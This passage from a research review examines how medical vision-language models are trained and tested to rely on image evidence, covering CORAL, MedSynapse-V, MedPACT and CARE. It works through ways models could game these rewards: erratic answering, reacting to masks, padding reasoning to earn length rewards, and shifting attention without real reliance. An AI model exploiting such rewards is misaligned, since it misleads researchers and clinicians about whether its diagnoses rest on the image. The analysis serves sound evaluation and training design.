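|---|---|---|
| Turns | Three questions, each followed by its answer | The image, the boxes, the findings and the questions about them |
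| One chain | One question, followed by one long answer | The image, the boxes and the findings |
| Separate items | One question and its answer | The image only |

None of the published experiments trained a vision-language model on all three arrangements. Liu and Song compared turns with separate items, as did Guan and colleagues. Le-Duc and colleagues compared one chain with the diagnosis alone. *Dialogue is Better Than Monologue* (2025) trained two small text-only models on medical questions and articles, either in their original form or rewritten as dialogues, but rewriting can change the content as well as the format.

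Each version would need identically worded answers and the same number of passes through them, or the comparison would have the same problem as the chest X-ray experiment. Doctors who didn't know the diagnosis should write the findings, so that the text can't just restate it.

Every trained model should then be tested in all three formats, making nine combinations. Otherwise a model might score best only because the test format matched its training. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) has a suitable control for text-only cases, in which a model gets the same evidence either over several turns or in one prompt. With images, the single prompt would include the model's own boxes and findings from the conversation, unchanged, so that only the turns differed.

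Accuracy alone wouldn't answer the question. Each model would also need an erasure test to check grounding and a test with edited findings to check mediation. For a model trained on separate items, both tests would have to use one of the staged formats, because the model writes no findings when asked directly for a diagnosis.

The test set would also have to be larger than most in this field. If two models each pass a test about 70% of the time, around 1,900 images per model are needed for a three-point difference to be twice its standard error, or somewhat fewer if the analysis pairs their answers. Training several models per format with different random seeds would show whether such a small difference is consistent.

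If turns and one chain did equally well, and both beat separate items, the benefit would come from having the findings in the context rather than from the conversation. If all three did equally well, the benefit would come from the labels. Turns would need to beat one chain on the erasure and editing tests to show that the dialogue format makes a diagnosis more faithful. Even if they tied, a doctor who corrects the model between turns might still get better diagnoses, but testing that would require a doctor in the conversation.

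## Can training make a model use the evidence it cites?

Rearranging the training text into dialogue turns or reasoning chains still rewards a model only for matching the reference text. Rewarding only correct answers doesn't solve this, since Zafar and colleagues found that it could make answers less sensitive to the image.

Some methods add a reward for marking the right place. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* rewards the average IoU of the boxes a model draws around parts of the chest. *UR²-MLLM* (2026) uses a separate network to score how well a sentence in a radiology report fits the pixels inside its box, then subtracts the average score for random boxes of the same size. This removes the reward for sentences that would fit any part of the X-ray. But both rewards measure a match, as does the extra loss that Le-Duc and colleagues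 used on S-Chain, and a model could also achieve a match by putting a common finding in its usual place.

Better training examples may also help. For *CheXthought*, 501 radiologists and trainees described chest X-rays aloud while using a cursor to trace the areas they were talking about. Models trained on these recordings scored significantly higher on visual faithfulness than models trained on the same X-rays paired with either ordinary reports or reasoning written by GPT-5.2. Still, this training rewards a model for imitating people who used the image rather than for using the image itself.

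To reward dependence itself, researchers have to change the image during training and measure how the model's output responds.

### Rewarding a changed answer

*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* does this with CORAL, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on pairs of similar images. For each training question, the researchers searched a pool of medical images for the one most like the original but with a different stored answer, known as a hard negative. They measured similarity using CLIP, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. The 5,778 pairs had an average similarity of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

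During training, the model answers the same question with both images. Its reward is

reward = [the answer for the original image is right] + 0.5 × [the two answers differ]

where each bracket counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. A right answer that changes with the image earns 1.5, and a right answer that stays the same earns 1. A model that answers from the wording alone never gets the bonus.

The researchers tested CORAL on 400 questions from PathVQA, PMC-VQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. Accuracy rose by 6.7 points, from 56.5% to 63.3% (95% confidence interval for the gain 0.75 to 12.5 points). The share of questions the model got wrong with the real image but right with a scrambled one fell by 8.0 points, from 14.0% to 6.0%.

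Yet CORAL was less sensitive to the image than the original model. Scrambling the image changed 30.2% of CORAL's answers, compared with 48.2% of the original model's. This is odd because training rewarded CORAL for changing its answers. The researchers acknowledge the drop and call their method useful but incomplete.

The other figures are mixed. The visual reliance score, which is the share of questions on which the real image helped minus the share on which it hurt, rose from 12.8 to 16.5 points, but the rise wasn't statistically significant. These scores imply that the real image helped the original model on about 26.8% of questions and CORAL on 22.5%. After training, the real image therefore helped slightly less often but hurt less than half as often, as one would hope from a model that reads images better.

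But CORAL's accuracy also improved without the real image. When a grey rectangle replaced the image, accuracy rose by 7.5 points, slightly more than with the real image. With no image, it rose by 16.3 points, from 34.5% to 50.8%. Much of the overall gain could therefore come from learning which answers are common in these benchmarks, three of which also supplied the training questions. The biggest gain on a single benchmark was 15 points, on PMC-VQA, where the share of questions on which the image hurt the model's answer didn't fall.

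VQA-RAD, the one benchmark that wasn't in the training data, gives better evidence for the method. The share of its questions where the image hurt performance fell by 14 percentage points, the largest drop among the four benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 6 points, but with only 100 questions, that could be chance.

A model can exploit this reward because the bonus doesn't depend on why the answer changed. Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 70% of yes-or-no questions. A model that always answers "yes" earns 0.70 on average. A model that tosses a coin is right half the time and gets the 0.5 bonus for changing its answer half the time, so it averages 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A model that reads the images carefully would earn more than either, but one that reads them poorly could earn more by answering erratically, or by reacting to a different scanner or a label in the corner.

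A second problem is that the published rule requires the two answers to differ but doesn't require the two questions to match. For example, the original question might be "Is there a fracture?" while the similar image's stored answer is "no" to a question about the heart. That answer doesn't establish whether the second image shows a fracture, so the bonus may reward the model for changing an answer that should have stayed the same.

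Lotfinia and colleagues used swaps between images with the same label for testing. Penalising changed answers on such swaps during training would close much of the first loophole. CORAL's main results also leave out the hard-negative swaps, so they don't show whether the model learned the behaviour that earned the bonus.

### Hiding the region that should matter

Replacing the whole image changes many things at once. A narrower method hides one region and rewards the model if its original answer then becomes less likely. *ASTERISM* (2026) describes several general methods that compare a model's outputs on an original image and a masked or altered version.

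*MedSynapse-V* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to medical images, though its model doesn't write a chain of thought. A segmentation network, which outlines organs and lesions, processes the image, and a small module condenses the result into 16 lists of numbers. The model receives these after the question, as if they were extra tokens.

Let *M* be the 16 lists, and let *M*′ be the same lists after blanking the region that the segmentation network is most confident about. The reward for dependence is

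Σₜ log [ p(*x*ₜ | *V*, *Q*, *M*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) / p(*x*ₜ | *V*, *Q*, *M*′, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) ]

If blanking the region lowers a word's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, that word adds log 4, or about 1.39, to the total. Training adds half of this total to a reward of 1 for a right answer.

With the accuracy reward alone, the model averaged 63.6% on five benchmarks. Adding the dependence reward raised this to 67.7%. Zhu and colleagues then varied which region they blanked:

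| Region blanked during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most confident region | 67.7% |
| Second most confident region | 66.5% |
| Random candidate region | 65.2% |
| None (accuracy reward only) | 63.6% |

The choice of region matters, but blanking a random region still produced 1.6 points of the 4.1-point gain. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method tolerates imperfect masks. It also suggests that part of the gain comes from rewarding the model for reacting to any blanked region, relevant or not.

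The photograph *V* is the same in the top and bottom of the fraction. Only the 16 lists change, so the reward encourages the model to use them, not to look at the lesion in the photograph. In the last stage of training, the model learns to produce the lists from its own image features, without the segmentation network. Zhu and colleagues judge the finished model by its accuracy and show heatmaps for a retinal photograph and a skin image, but they don't report whether its answers change when someone hides a lesion.

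As published, the sum has no upper limit and also applies to wrong answers. A wrong diagnosis made of two words like the one above would earn 0.5 × 2 × 1.39 = 1.39, more than a right diagnosis that didn't depend on the region. *VisualFLIP* (2026), which covers general images, bases its bonus on how much the model's word probabilities change when a mask covers only the critical box, but limits the bonus so that a wrong answer can never outrank a right one. In three of four categories, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better on both of the paper's measures with this reward than with an accuracy reward alone. *Evidence-RL* (2026) also rewards dependence on the region that holds the evidence, and reports better performance for four models across nine benchmarks.

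These methods need someone or something to identify the right region. *Same Answer, Different Evidence* (2026) needs no such labels. It masks the region the model attended to while writing its response, then gives more reward to responses whose words become less likely as a result. But a response that relied heavily on the wrong part of the image would also earn the bonus. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) uses masking to find the words that depend on the evidence, then rewards a right answer if the model paid more attention to the image at those words. A model might earn that reward by shifting its attention to the image without relying on it any more than before.

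All masking rewards also risk teaching a model to react to the mask. In tests by Lotfinia and colleagues, blacking out a matching area elsewhere in the image changed almost as many of Qwen3-VL's right answers as blacking out the finding. A reward based only on hiding the finding would therefore mostly reward a reaction to the blacked-out rectangle. *Counterfactual Anatomy-guided Spatial-Temporal Decoding for Annotation-Free Hallucination Mitigation in Medical VLMs* (2026), which intervenes while a model is answering rather than during training, hides regions both by blurring them and by filling them with an average value, so a single kind of artefact is less likely to explain the result. Subtracting the effect of an equal mask elsewhere would address the problem more directly.

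Sometimes the answer shouldn't change, as when a mask hides one of several haemorrhages. *SIVA-RL* (2026) accounts for this by measuring how much the model's results worsen after a change to the image. If they get much worse, training encourages the model to distinguish the two images, and if they barely change, it encourages consistency. But a model that already ignores a lesion won't do any worse when the lesion is hidden, so training could reinforce the habit. The paper also warns that higher accuracy on medical questions isn't evidence of better grounding, and recommends checking the gains with text-only and blank-image controls.

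### Credit for a useful look

In a staged dialogue, the model marks a region but usually receives no new view of it. Cheng, Meng and colleagues trained a model, MedPACT, that can request a close-up (*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Immediate and Prospective Credit Assignment*, 2026). The model writes the coordinates of a box, a program crops and enlarges that part of the image, and the model continues with the crop in its context. It can zoom again or answer at any time.

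The training method judges each crop by the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. Call this probability *U*. A crop earns immediate credit only if it beats two alternatives, answering without it and receiving a patch of the same size from elsewhere in the image:

immediate credit = min(*U* with crop − *U* without crop, *U* with crop − average *U* with other patches)

In one chest X-ray example, *U* was 0.321 before the crop, 0.867 after it and 0.401 on average with other patches. The value after the crop is 0.546 higher than the first figure and 0.466 higher than the last, so the credit is the smaller difference, 0.466. Comparing the crop with other patches improves on simple masking because every version contains an intact piece of the same image. If the model became more confident just because it had zoomed in, the other patches would raise *U* as well.

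A crop can also be useful because it helps the model choose where to look next. To measure this, Cheng and colleagues have the model propose its next step after seeing the real crop and, separately, after seeing other patches. They then carry out all the proposals with the real crop in the context, so that only the choice of next step differs. In one tissue image, the first crop lowered *U* from 0.672 to 0.484, but the next steps it prompted brought *U* to 0.851 on average, compared with 0.713 for those prompted by other patches. The crop is credited with the difference, 0.138, for guiding the next step. As a further check, the crop and the next step together must do better than both answering immediately and continuing without the crop.

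Each crop's score is the larger of the two credits minus a small threshold. This score can be negative, which discourages needless zooming, and it applies only to the words that request the crop. A correct final answer earns a separate reward.

The 8-billion-parameter MedPACT beat the model it started from by an average of 9.0 points on six benchmarks, although both could zoom. On four of them, it beat a version trained only on right answers by 5.8 points. The benefit depends on zooming. On OmniMedVQA and PMC-VQA, which supplied the training questions, MedPACT averaged 75.1% with zooming and 67.2% without. The version trained only on right answers scored about 67% either way, so the extra credit seems to have taught the model to benefit from zooming.

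Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the chosen regions help a different model. They had each model select two crops per question and gave these to the original, untrained model. It scored 65.0% with MedPACT's crops and 62.3% with its own, so choosing better regions adds a few points by itself. The rest of MedPACT's advantage may come from reading the crops better, or from a trained habit of zooming that makes the model do worse when the tool is off.

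Swapping the crops would help separate these explanations, but the experiments include only a limited version of this test. On 100 questions, Cheng and colleagues replaced a crop with other patches and compared the next steps the model proposed. An independent reader was 2.8 points more accurate after the steps prompted by the real crop than after those prompted by the replacements (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.1). When they also removed the coordinates and earlier reasoning from the context, the advantage fell to 2.1 points and could have been chance. They don't report how often MedPACT's final diagnosis changes when its crop comes from the wrong place, or how well the model performs with another patient's image.

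The credit estimates are also noisy. When the comparison patch was identical to the real crop, the method still credited the crop with guiding the next look in 4.2% of estimates.

For staged diagnosis, the larger limitation is that the credit doesn't cover what the model writes about the crop. A model could request a useful close-up and pick the right option while describing a finding that isn't there. In one failure on a CT scan, the crop fully covered the marked lesion, an abnormally dense area in the lower thoracic spine, but MedPACT kept its earlier description of bone destruction in a lumbar vertebra. It also zoomed an average of only 0.43 times per question on the two training benchmarks, so it answered most questions without marking any region.

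### Evidence from separate models

Another way to make a model use evidence is to have other models supply it. In *CARE* (2026), by Du, Wang and colleagues, one small vision-language model names the structures or findings relevant to the question, a segmentation network outlines them, and a second vision-language model answers. The answering model receives the full image plus one of three views: a close-up of the region, a mask showing its position, or a mask that covers the whole image and so singles out no region.

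This division lets researchers train and check each part separately. Training rewards the model that names structures when its names are close in meaning to the correct ones. The network that outlines them learned from 170,000 images with existing outlines. The model that answers is rewarded for a right answer, the required format and, up to a limit, longer reasoning, but none of these rewards requires it to use the region.

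The reward for length raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 73.5% to 74.9%. Du and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning makes the model use the visual evidence, but any text of the right length could earn this reward.

The comparison of the three views comes close to testing whether the model depends on the local evidence. The 10-billion-parameter version scored 74.9% with the close-up, 74.8% with the position mask and 74.0% with the mask that marks nothing, so withholding the local evidence lowered the score by only about a point. Training and testing without any of these views gave 72.4%, so most of the gain from the views remained without the local evidence. As with FundusExpert, training with regions may have taught the model to read the whole image better.

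The quality of the regions seems to matter in the full system, where GPT-5 chooses the view and reviews the answer. Replacing the segmentation network with a weaker one lowered the average from 77.5% to 74.1%. The system therefore probably doesn't ignore the regions, but this result doesn't show which answers depend on them.

GPT-5's review also improves the results. Without it, the coordinated system scored 74.8%, about the same as a simple majority vote over the three views. The review corrected 4.8% of the answers and changed 3.1% from right to wrong. Du and colleagues added it because their accuracy reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. GPT-5 checks whether each answer agrees with the reasoning before it, but an answer can agree with the reasoning without having come from it.

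### Testing with a different change

The four medical systems need different data, and their tests measure different things:

| System | Training signal | Data needed besides questions and answers | Test of dependence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | Right answer, plus a changed answer on a similar image | Similar images with different stored answers | Grey, scrambled and missing images | Accuracy up 6.7 points, image sensitivity down 18.0 |
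| MedSynapse-V | Right answer, plus words that depend on a region's features | Regions from a segmentation network | None reported on the finished model | Accuracy up 4.1 points over the accuracy reward alone |
| MedPACT | Right answer, plus crops that beat other patches | None | Zoom turned off; crops swapped to test the next step | About 8 points lower without zoom; real crops led to slightly better next steps |
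| CARE | Right answer, format and length | Outlined structures to train the specialist models | Local view replaced with a mask that marks nothing | About 1 point lower |

A model trained to respond to one kind of image change should also be tested on a different kind. If training covers lesions with grey rectangles, a test with the same rectangles might only show that the model has learned to respond to them. CORAL's tests used different changes from its training, and they revealed the drop in image sensitivity. The erasure test by Gurram and colleagues would suit a model trained with masks.

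For a staged dialogue, the reward would also have to cover the written findings. Training could reuse the erasure test for the retinal dialogue and reward the model only if its findings and grade changed when the haemorrhages were erased but not after the control edit. This would reward both grounding and image dependence, but it wouldn't guarantee mediation, because the image could change the findings and the grade separately.

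Rewarding mediation is harder. If training edited the written findings but kept the photograph the same, rewarding the model for changing its diagnosis to match would teach it to trust false text over the image. Trusting the text over the image lowered MedGemma's accuracy in Bhowal and Mahanta's tests. Training could instead replace the photograph and the findings together, then remove the photograph before the last turn, so the model would have to diagnose from findings that were true of an image it could no longer use. None of the four systems trains this way, and a model that did might still diagnose from the photograph and ignore its findings once the photograph was back.
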